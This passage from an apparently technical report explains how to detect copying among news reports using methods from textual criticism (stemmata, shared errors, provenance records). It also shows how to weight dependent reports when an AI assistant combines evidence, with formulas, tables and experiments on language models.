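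The difficulty is the number of possible histories. In a family of n documents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the tree already uses n − 1 of them. That leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 places for an extra link. Each link may be present or absent, so a single tree allows

2^((n − 1)(n − 2)/2) − 1

patterns of mixing, not counting the one with no mixing at all. The last column shows how much this number falls if there are only a few extra links.

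| Documents | Possible trees | Places for an extra link | Patterns of mixing per tree | Patterns with few extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 6 | 63 | 6 (at most one link) |
| 7 | 117,649 | 15 | 32,767 | 120 (at most two) |
| 10 | 1 billion | 36 | about 69 billion | 7,806 (at most three) |

One table in Hoenen's paper gives larger numbers, but they do not follow from this derivation. Hoenen concludes that a stemma is not always impossible when scribes mixed sources, because the difficulty depends on the size of the family and the amount of mixing. The model describes the possible histories but does not identify the right one. Hoenen suggests building the main tree first and then adding the extra links.

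A document's main source can be the wrong one to check when weighing evidence for a claim, because the claim may have come from another source. F may have taken nine tenths of its text from the second agency, but if it took from the first agency the claim that the fire started in the loading bay, it adds no further evidence for that claim.

### Partial remedies for mixing

Paul Maas wrote in 1937 that nobody had yet found a cure for contamination, and he dropped the "yet" in the last edition of his textbook. Scholars have since found a reasonably good remedy for the simplest kind, in which a scribe copied part of a text from one manuscript and the rest from another. A program can build a separate tree for each part and check whether any manuscript changes position. When Heikkilä did this for a life of St Symeon, a manuscript in Trier changed position in the second tree. The handwriting in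 this manuscript also changes where the two parts meet.

Heather Windram and colleagues borrowed a more exact test from molecular biology. It compares two witnesses, trying every possible break in the text to find where the rate of differences changes most. Suppose F and the first agency's story have 20 comparable details and differ on one of the first ten and eight of the last ten. An even spread would put 4.5 differences in each half. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the departure from an even spread, is 9.9 for a break after the tenth detail. The break with the highest value is the most likely place for a change of source. Because the test picks the highest of many values, researchers should check that shuffled data rarely produce one as high.

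This test would suit an article that follows one agency and then the other, but journalists often mix their sources throughout. Heikkilä knows of no program that handles such mixing reliably. The best programs misplaced the only mixed copy in the artificial tradition *Notre Besoin*, but put the four mixed copies of *Heinrichi* roughly where they belonged.

Scholars developed the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method for the New Testament, whose manuscripts are thoroughly mixed. They draw a small stemma for each place where the manuscripts vary, showing which reading came from which, and use all the stemmata together to identify each manuscript's likely ancestors, of which there can be several. One scholar declared this mixing, or contamination, "a problem no longer", but more recent studies found that the method does not always succeed.

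Its first step would suit news better than a single tree does, because a reader who wants to know where the fire started needs the history of that claim, not of whole articles. If a program lists origins separately for each claim, it can list the first agency as F's origin for the cause and the second as F's origin for the number of firefighters, without merging the two agencies or adding a new origin.

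### The same error made twice

Two scribes may independently skip the same name in a list. They may also, Roelli notes, make the same eye-skip, which can happen when a word occurs twice on a page. The scribe copies as far as the first occurrence, looks back at the second and continues from there, leaving out everything in between.

People can also make the same correction independently. In Roelli's handbook, Aidan Conti gives an example from the *Legenda aurea*, a medieval collection of saints' lives. The collection dates the Arab conquest of Sicily to 331, a mistake its author took from a source. Some later copies have the correct date, 831, which more than one scribe may have supplied independently. An editor who assumed the author had got the date right would treat the copies with 331 as a family, although they only preserve what the author wrote.

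Reporters also make some mistakes independently. Suppose the harbour fire broke out at two o'clock on a Wednesday morning, and one reporter in three would write that it happened on Tuesday night. By the earlier formula, sharing this mistake raises the probability of copying from 0.20 to only 0.39. A program that wrongly assumes a rate of one in fifty would calculate 0.91.

### Corrections and rewrites

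A corrected error can hide a real connection. Bessarion's manuscript was a copy of one that the philosopher George Pachymeres wrote out in Constantinople in the thirteenth century. Scholars thought Pachymeres's copy belonged to a separate line of descent because it lacked some mistakes found in five Renaissance manuscripts.

A Latin translation showed that Pachymeres had corrected mistakes in the manuscript he copied. William of Moerbeke had made the translation from another Greek manuscript, which belonged to an older branch of the family, yet the translation shared some of the mistakes that Pachymeres's copy lacked. Those mistakes must therefore have been older than both branches and present in Pachymeres's source. Macé and her colleague Carlos Steel concluded that he had copied the same lost manuscript from which the five others descend. Nobody could have discovered this by comparing only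 his copy with those five.

Bara points out that a language model told only to paraphrase a report may also correct or add to it from what it learned in training. If the agency's story gives the wrong year for the opening of the harbour, the rewrite may give the right one. It may then look better informed than its source, even though its information about the fire is no better.

A rewrite can also remove errors without correcting them. According to Roelli, whoever shortened the *Liber Aurelii* often left out whatever was hard to understand. Garbled passages are likely to contain the most distinctive errors, so such cuts remove some of the best evidence of the source. A journalist who replaces "47 firefighters" with "dozens of firefighters" also removes evidence, because the new phrase fits both 47 and 74 and so can't count for or against copying. This is one reason detectors miss so many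 rewrites, and why finding no shared error is weak evidence that two reports are independent.

Some rewriters add evidence of their own. Gerard of Cremona revised Plato of Tivoli's Latin translation of the *Centiloquium* by checking it against the Arabic and changing some 400 passages. In those passages, his version is also separate evidence for the Arabic text. Similarly, a journalist who checks parts of an agency story before rewriting it combines copied material with independent evidence.

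### Two reporters and one language model

Shared errors may also mislead when independent reporters use the same language model. Suppose two reporters interview different witnesses to the fire, and each has the model turn their notes into an article. Both sets of notes call Ruys "HM", for harbour master, and the model expands this to "head of maintenance" in both articles.

An editor would see such an odd shared mistake as strong evidence of copying. If one in fifty independent reporters would make the mistake, finding it in both reports multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. But if both reporters used the model, and it expands "HM" this way half the time, the multiplier is only 1.8. A researcher could estimate how often the model makes the mistake by giving it invented notes with the same abbreviation.

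Bara found that one small language model repeated its own errors. The model read short memos about invented companies and had to work out each company's revenue from three figures. Its errors in separate readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.719 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Averaging 32 readings reduced the variance of the error by only 18%, compared with about 65% if the reading errors had been independent. The two reporters' notes differ, however, so errors in their articles may be less correlated than errors in repeated readings of one memo.

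Different models can also share errors, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin's test for related models relies on this. Two newspapers that use differently named writing tools might therefore print the same mistakes if both tools derive from one model.

Whether the two articles count as independent depends on the claim. Suppose the model also added to both articles a plausible guess that a forklift charger had started the fire. That claim comes only from the model, and neither reporter's visit to the harbour supports it. The articles remain independent for everything that came from the interviews. A program would lose a real second witness if it merged the articles completely, and would count the model's guess twice if it always treated them as separate.

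### The same reports, two possible histories

Bara's theorem, mentioned at the start of this report, puts a number on the error that a reader cannot avoid without knowing where reports came from. It rests on five premises:

1. The claim is as likely to be true as false.
2. Each of two reports gives a yes-or-no answer, which is right with the same probability p. This probability is between a half and 1, and the reader knows it.
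3. In one possible history, the second report is an exact copy of the first.
4. In the other, the two reports are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed.
5. The reader sees both answers but has no information about which history is the real one.

Suppose both reports affirm the claim. If the second is a copy, the correct probability is p. If they are independent, it is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is higher. Any fixed rule for turning the reports into a probability must give the same answer in both cases, because it receives the same information. In at least one case, its answer will therefore be wrong by at least half the difference:

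δ(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

When p is 0.7, the two correct answers are 0.700 and 0.845. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 in either case. Choosing an answer at random does not help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one case.

For two reports, the unavoidable error is at most about 0.075, and it falls to 0.024 when each report is right 95% of the time. The error can be larger with more reports. If ten matching reports are each right 70% of the time, the probability that they are right is 0.700 if nine are copies of the tenth and 0.9998 if all ten are independent. The best compromise between those two values is wrong by 0.15.

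The theorem still allows similar wording to count as evidence of copying, and Bara says so explicitly, though wording cannot identify copying in every case. The second premise matters because when each report contains only one yes-or-no answer and is right 70% of the time, two independent reports agree 58% of the time, so agreement is weak evidence of copying.

Articles contain many more details. If articles share three unrelated errors, each of which one independent reporter in fifty would make, the odds of copying rise by a factor of about 65,000. Independent reporters could still make all three errors by chance, so no rule could always distinguish copying from independent reporting. But such coincidences would be so rare that a reader could usually ignore them. The theorem matters most for short, accurate reports in conventional language, which contain few unusual details.

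The theorem also requires a rule to be right in every case. A reader who knows how often reports of a certain kind are copies can still do well on average without knowing the history of any particular pair.

### Changing the wording and the origin separately

Bara also tested a program that sorts reports into groups by the similarity of their explanations. The experiment used 200 sets of memos about invented companies' revenue. Each condition had four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four different ones. Another program then replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, in either similar or different wording, and left the revenue estimate unchanged.

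Making the wording different raised the average number of groups found by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, too little to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.120).

Adjusting the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. At the threshold Bara chose to balance performance across the conditions, the program merged 62% of the pairs from different memos when their wording was similar, and separated 85% of the pairs from the same memo when their wording differed. No other threshold reduced the larger of these two error rates.

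The memos had a tiny effect partly because of the experiment's design. The program that supplied the stock explanations never read the memos or the estimates, so the explanations contained no trace of their origin. Bara had first asked the language model to write in two styles, but this changed how accurately it read the memos, which would have confounded the comparison. The final experiment shows that superficial wording can mislead this kind of program, but not how much the explanations in real reports reveal about their origin.

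The revenue estimates, which the grouping program did not use, might have been more helpful. Reports based on the same memo share any error in the memo and, as Bara's other results show, much of the model's misreading of it. Their estimates should therefore tend to be close together. This applies the editors' principle of shared errors to numbers.

### What provenance records add

In *The Genealogy of Texts*, Bordalejo distinguishes the history of a text, which software can infer from variants, from the history of its manuscripts, which also requires outside evidence. Several manuscripts of the Old Norse poem *Svipdagsmál* contain notes on their date, scribe or source. With this evidence, Peter Robinson showed that three of the manuscripts formed a chain, each copied from the one before. A parsimony program that used only the text placed the three next to each other but could not show which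 was copied from which.

Outside evidence can also show that a source is older than the document containing it. In 1548, Luca Martini corrected a printed copy of the *Divine Comedy* against a manuscript, now lost, that he dated to 1330 in a note. Without the note, scholars would have had much less reason to think that his corrections came from a source older than any surviving manuscript.

Metales and colleagues suggest using several kinds of records to detect copying in news. An agency's credit can identify its stories, a register of owners can show which newspapers share articles, and a press release can be matched to the articles that reproduce it. Publication times may also help, since copies often appear within hours of their source. A credit can connect a thoroughly reworded article to reprints of the same agency story even if they no longer share any unusual phrase.

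Citations can connect documents whose wording was never similar. For example, five health websites may each describe a drug in their own words but cite the same study. A trial number likewise connects the two STRIVE papers on erenumab. Citations and trial numbers supply the information that the fifth premise of Bara's theorem excludes.

Records still need interpretation. Bordalejo describes Ch, a manuscript of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* copied in about 1460. Textual critics mostly ignored it because it was late, but its text is close to the earliest versions. Similarly, a web page published today may contain the first, uncorrected version of a news agency's story.

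### What provenance records cannot prove

A shared credit or trial number is good evidence of a common origin, but different credits or trial numbers do not prove independence. The agency's informant and the watchman may both have heard about the loading bay from the same security guard. If neither mentioned the guard, the records would show two origins where there was only one. Bara points out that, in general, records can establish that one report derives from another but cannot rule out every hidden common cause.

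Records can also be false. If a system gives more weight to independent origins, publishers have a reason to hide where their stories came from. Someone could also discredit a true story by falsely labelling independent reports as reprints, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected even true claims after the one-source note.

Bara suggests that cryptography might help. Publishers could commit to a list of their sources and then prove that two lists do not overlap, without revealing any names. A journalist could use this to show that two accounts came from different people while keeping both anonymous. But the proof would cover only the sources that publishers had declared, and Bara leaves open how to motivate publishers to declare them all.

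Collusion between outlets is even harder to detect. Metales and colleagues simulated it by inserting a false claim into pairs of real articles that had independently reported the same event. Their detectors linked 5 of 513 such pairs (1.0%), about the same as the rate at which they wrongly linked independent reports of true claims (1.2%). Showing the language model phi4 only one report per linked group therefore made almost no difference: it accepted 62% of the false claims when it saw all the reports and 61% after filtering. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate origins accepted 99% of them.

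The detectors had nothing to find in this test because the articles were connected only by the inserted claim. Real outlets that coordinate may leave other traces, such as a common owner, shared funding or a habit of publishing the same claims at the same time. To discover these, a search assistant would have to look beyond the articles and probably compare what the outlets had published about many events.

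## How much weight dependent reports deserve

An exact copy adds nothing to the report it repeats, but many reports that share an origin are not exact copies. Suppose two reporters separately ask the night watchman when the harbour fire started. One writes down the time correctly and the other mishears it. A reader with both articles knows more about what the watchman said than a reader with one, but neither article can correct a mistake the watchman made. Together, the two articles therefore deserve slightly more weight than one report, but less than two independent reports.

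Bara uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, to show that all the reports derived from one origin cannot together contain more information about the truth than the origin does. A second report can still add information if the first captured only part of what the origin contained.

### A shared error and separate errors

How much another report adds depends on how large the shared error is compared with the separate ones. Suppose the watchman's estimate of the time has a standard deviation of 9 minutes around the true time, and each reporter adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Variances (squared standard deviations) of unrelated errors add up, so one report has a variance of 81 + 9 = 90.

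Now average the times in k such reports. The watchman's error is the same in all of them, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The reporters' errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to 9/k. In general, if σ² is the variance of the shared error and ν² that of each separate error, the average has variance

σ² + ν²/k.

The average of n fully independent reports of the same quality would have variance (σ² + ν²)/n. The effective number of reports is the n that makes the two variances equal:

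n = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/k) = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. In this model, it equals the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared error. For the watchman, ρ is 81/90, or 0.9. The table shows the effective number for several values of ρ.

| Reports from one origin | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
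|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.11 |

The last row is 1/ρ, the ceiling that the shared error sets. An unlimited number of reporters interviewing the watchman would reduce the standard deviation only from about 9.5 minutes to 9. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many reports. A hundred reports with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about nine independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analysed this kind of model and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

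If the four articles that descend from the agency's story have errors with a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because each newspaper checked a little for itself, they are worth 4/3.7, or about 1.08, independent reports. The harbour reporter's article adds one more, for a total of 2.08. If each report is right 70% of the time, the earlier odds calculation gives a probability of about 0.854 for 2.08 reports and 0.845 for two, so counting origins is nearly right here. It would be a poor approximation for five reports with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.27.

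The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution, all reports are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. News reports will rarely meet all three conditions.

### Getting the correlations from a family tree

Some pairs of reports are more closely related than others, and a family tree can show which. Biologists use trees this way when they compare species, because closely related species tend to be alike and are not separate pieces of evidence. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, gave an effective number for any tree:

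n = **1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**.

R is the table of correlations between all pairs. The formula inverts that table as a matrix and adds up all the entries of the result. If every pair has the same correlation, it reduces to the formula above.

R can be calculated from the lengths of the tree's branches. Two documents share the errors that arose before their paths from the root split, so the length of the shared path is their covariance. In the fire example, the true time is at the root and every report's path has length 1. A branch of length 0.9 leads from the root to the agency's story, and four branches of length 0.1 lead from there to the articles. A separate branch of length 1 leads from the root to the harbour reporter's article. Any two of the four related articles share 0.9 of their path, the harbour reporter's article shares none of its path with them, and the effective number is again 2.08.

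If the rewrite D came from the reprint C, and the two share 0.95 of their path, the effective number falls only from 2.081 to 2.075. So when the members of a family already share most of their errors, working out the family's exact shape is hardly worth the trouble for this purpose.

The root of the tree has to be the fact in question, whereas the root of a stemma is normally a document. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) explains that species count as fully independent if they all branch directly from the root, in a star. Fifty reprints of one agency story about a fire also form a star, but with the story at its centre. Without the branch that connects the story to the truth, the formula for effective sample size would count them as fifty independent reports. That count would be right for an editor recovering the agency's wording from fifty separately made copies,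 but badly wrong for a reader who wanted to know when the fire started.

Using real trees, Ané calculated that 49 mammal species were equivalent to only 6.11 independent ones for estimating a trait of their common ancestor, and that 25 plant species were equivalent to 5.54. Adding species cannot raise the number above mT/t, where m is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the tips. For the fire reports, the bound is 2 × 1/0.9, or 2.22, no matter how many newspapers reprint the agency.

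For both of Ané's trees, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as high an effective number as the full set. The best choices came from lineages that had split off early. A research assistant that can read only a few documents should likewise choose one from each major branch rather than several from the same branch.

Using a stemma of news reports in this way requires several assumptions:

- The tree is correct. Ané assumes that it is known without error, which is far from true of the reconstructed trees in the tests described earlier.
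- Branch lengths measure errors about the claim. A stemma's branches usually measure changes in wording, and a journalist can rewrite every sentence without touching the time of the fire.
- Errors accumulate along a branch in proportion to its length. A journalist who corrects the agency's mistake breaks this rule.
- Once two branches separate, their errors are unrelated. Two newspapers that use the same language model may break this one.
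- Each document has a single parent, so nobody has mixed sources.

The second assumption is probably the least realistic. It is safer to use the stemma to group related reports, and then estimate ρ from earlier claims that have since been shown to be true or false. For instance, one could check how often newspapers that reworked an agency story repeated its mistakes.

Which count to use also depends on its purpose. In *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, Bartoszek (2015) warns that ignoring correlations makes confidence intervals too narrow, but also argues that Ané's number measures only how well the data determine an average. Bartoszek proposes another measure, based on how much of each observation the others cannot predict. It gives about 1.40 for the four related fire reports, compared with 1.08 for Ané's. Someone deciding how many distinct documents to keep in an archive might prefer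 the larger number, but Ané's is the relevant one for judging a single claim.

### When copying is only suspected

Often a reader cannot tell whether two reports are related. Suppose two reports affirm a claim that started at even odds, each is right 70% of the time, and, before they are compared, there is an even chance that the second copied the first. As before, the claim has a probability of 0.70 if the second is a copy and 0.845 if the reports are independent. Its overall probability is 0.753, which is below the midpoint of 0.772 because reports agree more often when one copies the other, so their agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 63%.

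That answer is too high because it ignores what the agreement reveals about copying. A copy always agrees with its source, while two independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 0.50 to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58) = 0.633.

The two answers need these updated weights:

0.633 × 0.700 + 0.367 × 0.845 = 0.753.

(The same 0.772 was the best compromise in Bara's theorem, but there the reader had no prior chance of copying to update.)

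For two reports the mistake is only about two percentage points, but it grows quickly with the number of reports. Suppose ten reports all affirm the claim, and they are equally likely to be ten independent reports or one report and nine copies. The claim's probability is 0.700 if nine are copies and 0.9998 if all ten are independent, and averaging these with the prior weights gives 0.85. But ten independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time would all agree less than 3% of the time. Their agreement therefore raises the probability of copying to 0.97, which makes the claim's probability only 0.708.

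The last column of the table gives this mistaken average.

| Agreeing reports | Prior chance of copying | Chance after agreement | Probability of the claim | Average with prior weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.822 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.753 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.709 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.708 | 0.850 |

Ten unanimous reports support the claim less than two agreeing reports do, because the example allows only two histories and ten fallible reporters are unlikely to all agree without copying. Two reporters who are each right 95% of the time will usually agree even without copying, so their agreement raises the chance of copying only from 0.50 to 0.525.

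The prior probability of copying should include any other evidence of copying. The wrong number of firefighters gave a probability of 0.95 that the reworded article was connected to the reprints. With that prior, the reworded article and one reprint together give the claim about the loading bay a probability of 0.704, hardly more than one report alone. If a program has already counted the matching statements about the loading bay as evidence of copying, however, updating on them again would count the same agreement twice and exaggerate the probability of copying.

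When nobody can estimate even roughly how likely copying is, Bara recommends cautious methods such as covariance intersection, which engineers developed to combine measurements whose errors may be related in unknown ways. The usual rule for independent measurements is to add their precisions (1 divided by the variance). Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions, so two equally precise measurements of one quantity count as one. This protects against double counting but loses all the benefit of a second report that was independent.

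### Confidence that grew faster than accuracy

Bara tested the shared-error model by having a small language model read the memos about invented companies' revenue. Bara drew each company's true revenue at random, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added a random error with a standard deviation of 50 to get the figure used in the memo. All the reports based on one memo shared that error, and the language model's misreadings added more.

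A program then combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it. With one report, coverage over 300 companies was 0.940. With 32 reports from the same memo, which the program treated as independent, coverage fell to 0.263. The intervals had become much narrower, as if each report were based on separate evidence, but the estimates had barely improved. The typical error was now 5.5 times the uncertainty the program calculated.

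Bara next specified in the program that the reports shared a memo, and applied the shared-error model. Coverage now stayed between 0.850 and 0.940 as the number of reports rose. This was a large improvement, but the intervals were still somewhat too narrow.

The correction still assumed that the model's errors in separate readings of one memo were unrelated, but their correlation was 0.719. The memo's own error accounted for about 33% of the variance, so with unrelated reading errors, 32 reports would be worth 2.85 independent ones. Adding the shared part of the reading errors raises ρ to 0.81, and the 32 reports are then worth only 1.22. When Bara included this correlation, coverage was between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports.

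Another set of trials kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them.

| Source of the 16 reports | Coverage if treated as independent | Coverage with the shared-error model |
|---|---|---|
| One memo | 0.400 | 0.860 |
| Sixteen memos | 0.927 | 0.927 |

The gap between the methods narrowed steadily as the number of memos rose. A large number of reports did no harm by itself, and neither did the correction when each report had its own origin.

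The results are clear, but the test was narrow. Bara used one small model and one type of invented document, and the program always had the correct record of which reports shared a memo. Mistakes in grouping real documents would add further error. Bara also decided to test correlated reading errors after the simpler correction had failed, although the estimate of the correlation came from companies that were not in the main test. Very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts, with 1.2% of them beyond three standard deviations instead of 0.27%.

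### Exact weights for yes-or-no reports

A claim such as "the fire started in the loading bay" is either true or false, so its errors cannot follow a normal distribution. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) derives exact weights for this kind of claim and tests whether language models apply them.

Each case has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two origins that observe it separately. Three reports descend from each origin. An origin is right with probability a, and each report has probability e of reversing what its origin observed. The researchers chose a and e so that a single report was right 65% of the time in every setting, while δ, the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same origin, was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

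If all three reports from one origin give the answer 1, they multiply the odds that the state is 1 by

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³].

The numerator is the chance of seeing the three reports if the state is 1. Either the origin was right and no report reversed it, or the origin was wrong and all three reversed it. The denominator is the chance of seeing them if the state is 0. When δ is 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, and the three reports multiply the odds by 2.87. One report would multiply them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports by 6.4. The contributions of independent reports add up on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the three reports are equivalent to 1.702 independent ones.

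| Correlation (δ) | Second report adds | Third report adds | Exact weight of three | k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The formula from the shared-error model is right at both extremes and about 7% to 10% too high in between. The error is larger with many reports. Once there are enough reports to show what the origin observed, the only remaining doubt is whether the origin was right, so the odds cannot rise by more than a factor of a/(1 − a). At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is equivalent to 1.77 independent reports, but the formula allows up to 3.33. An assistant that applied the formula to fifty reports of a yes-or-no claim could therefore still be considerably overconfident. The difference hardly matters for the fire, where the four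 related articles should count as 1.05 independent reports and the formula gives 1.08.

If three reports from one origin split two to one, together they count as exactly one report for the majority answer, provided the correlation between them is below 1. One yes and one no cancel out, and the remaining report counts in full.

### The cost of counting each origin once

Many systems avoid double counting by keeping one report per origin, or by telling the language model to do so. This is safe when the other reports are pure copies, but it discards any information they contain of their own. Shao and colleagues calculated the loss without a language model, by applying several rules to their cases and comparing the answers with the exact probabilities. The table gives the mean squared difference, so 0 is perfect and 0.0447 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

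| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only the first report from each origin | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count the majority answer from each origin once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Remove identical sentences, count the rest | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Count every report as a fifth of one | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

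Keeping the first report is worse than counting everything when the correlation is 0 or 0.3, partly because the other two reports from the same origin may both contradict the first. Taking the majority answer avoids this problem. It beats the first-report rule at every correlation below 1 and ties with it when the reports are perfect copies. Apart from that tie, it is the best of the five simple rules whenever there is any real dependence.

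Removing identical sentences did badly. In half of the cases, all six reports used the same sentence, such as "The state is 1", so the rule deleted independent reports. In the other half, the wording always differed, so the rule deleted nothing, even when the reports were fully dependent.

### Why the same instruction helps one model and harms another

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these cases to four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each prompt contained the six reports, the origin of each, the starting probability of the state and all the figures needed to calculate the exact answer. The models had to return a probability. One version of the prompt also included an instruction to count the earliest report from each origin once and ignore the others. The researchers later tested two open-weight models with slightly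 different instructions for the answer format.

The table shows each model's mean squared difference from the exact probability, at the two extremes of dependence.

| Model | δ = 0, no instruction | δ = 0, count once | δ = 1, no instruction | δ = 1, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |
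| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 | 0.0648 | 0.0293 | 0.0263 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0358 | 0.0328 | 0.0967 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0246 | 0.0501 | 0.0840 | 0.0411 |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. When given the instruction, they followed the rule perfectly and reproduced all of its error, which made their answers less accurate at every correlation below 1.

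Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports from one origin a weight of about 2.9 when they were perfect copies and should have counted as one. The instruction corrected this almost completely, but it also made Haiku discard good evidence when the reports were independent. It began to help more than it hurt somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and gave the reports too little weight. Its most common answer was the starting probability. When the reports were independent, it matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was also the starting probability. The instruction still improved its answers, apparently by making it give the reports more weight. At the other three levels of dependence, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

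How closely a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction is useful. The two most compliant models lost the most when the reports were independent, and the least compliant of the four commercial models gained. The grouping instruction did succeed for medical papers, but there GPT-5.5 had been making a mistake that the instruction was designed to correct.

A gentler alternative was a note that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same origin add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the commercial models, but it also helped them little. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the count-once rule. Grouping the reports under headings for their origins had a similarly small average effect on the four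 models, but it nearly doubled Gemma's error at full dependence.

In a separate check, the researchers replaced one report with either an exact copy or a paraphrase of another, and labelled the replacement with the origin of its content. Opus and Sol gave the copy and the paraphrase the same treatment, and gave a genuinely new report its correct extra weight. Models of this quality can evidently calculate how much weight dependent reports deserve if somebody supplies the numbers.

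Search results don't come with those numbers. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the correlation only as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the figures. They could hardly be expected to match it without them, but they still gave agreeing reports less weight as the correlation rose. In another run, the researchers told the models not to show any reasoning. Haiku's exact answers fell from 375 to 75, so the benefit of an instruction may depend on the rest of the prompt.

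For real systems, Shao and colleagues recommend that developers collect questions with known answers, run the model with and without the instruction, and compare the Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the correlation, but it takes many questions because the outcomes vary randomly. Developers should repeat it whenever they change the model or the prompt.

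### From a set of reports to a stated confidence

These results suggest a procedure for an assistant that has found several reports of the same claim. The example is the harbour fire, with reports that are right 70% of the time.

1. **List the reports that support or contradict the claim, and look for connections between them.** Shared errors and provenance records can both reveal them. Kawada and Kellis warn that even separate AI agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a type of model, a document collection or a tool.

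2. **Give each doubtful connection a probability.** The three reprints certainly come from the agency. The wrong number of firefighters gives a probability of 0.95 that the rewrite does too. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the agency's informant heard about the loading bay from the watchman, which would make the harbour reporter's article part of the same family for this claim.

3. **Work out the possible numbers of origins, and update them on the agreement.** Treating the two doubts as unrelated gives the second column of the table below. Agreement is more likely when there are fewer origins, so each figure is then multiplied by the chance that such a set of origins would agree (1 for one origin, 0.58 for two and 0.37 for three) and rescaled so that the total is 1.

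| Origins | Probability before agreement | Probability after agreement | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.700 |
| Two | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.845 |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.927 |

4. **Average the last column using the updated probabilities.** The result is 0.80. If related reports contain some evidence of their own, each family should count for slightly more than one report. The exact calculation for yes-or-no claims is better than the simple formula here, particularly for large families. Data-integration programs make a similar adjustment when they discount the votes of probable copiers.

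5. **Vary the guesses.** The 20% in the second step had little behind it. If it were 5%, the claim would get 0.84, and if it were 50%, 0.76. When a plausible change moves the answer this much, a call to the agency to ask about its informant may be worth more than another ten articles.

6. **Show the user both counts.** The assistant could write: "Five articles report that the fire started in the loading bay, but they probably go back to two original accounts, and possibly only one. The claim is about 80% likely to be true." A user who sees only the first number has no way of knowing that four of the articles came from one agency.

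7. **Check the stated probabilities against questions whose answers later become known.** About 80% of the claims that receive a probability of 0.80 should turn out to be true. Developers should check claims with many reports and few origins separately, because an overall average could hide overconfidence in exactly those cases.
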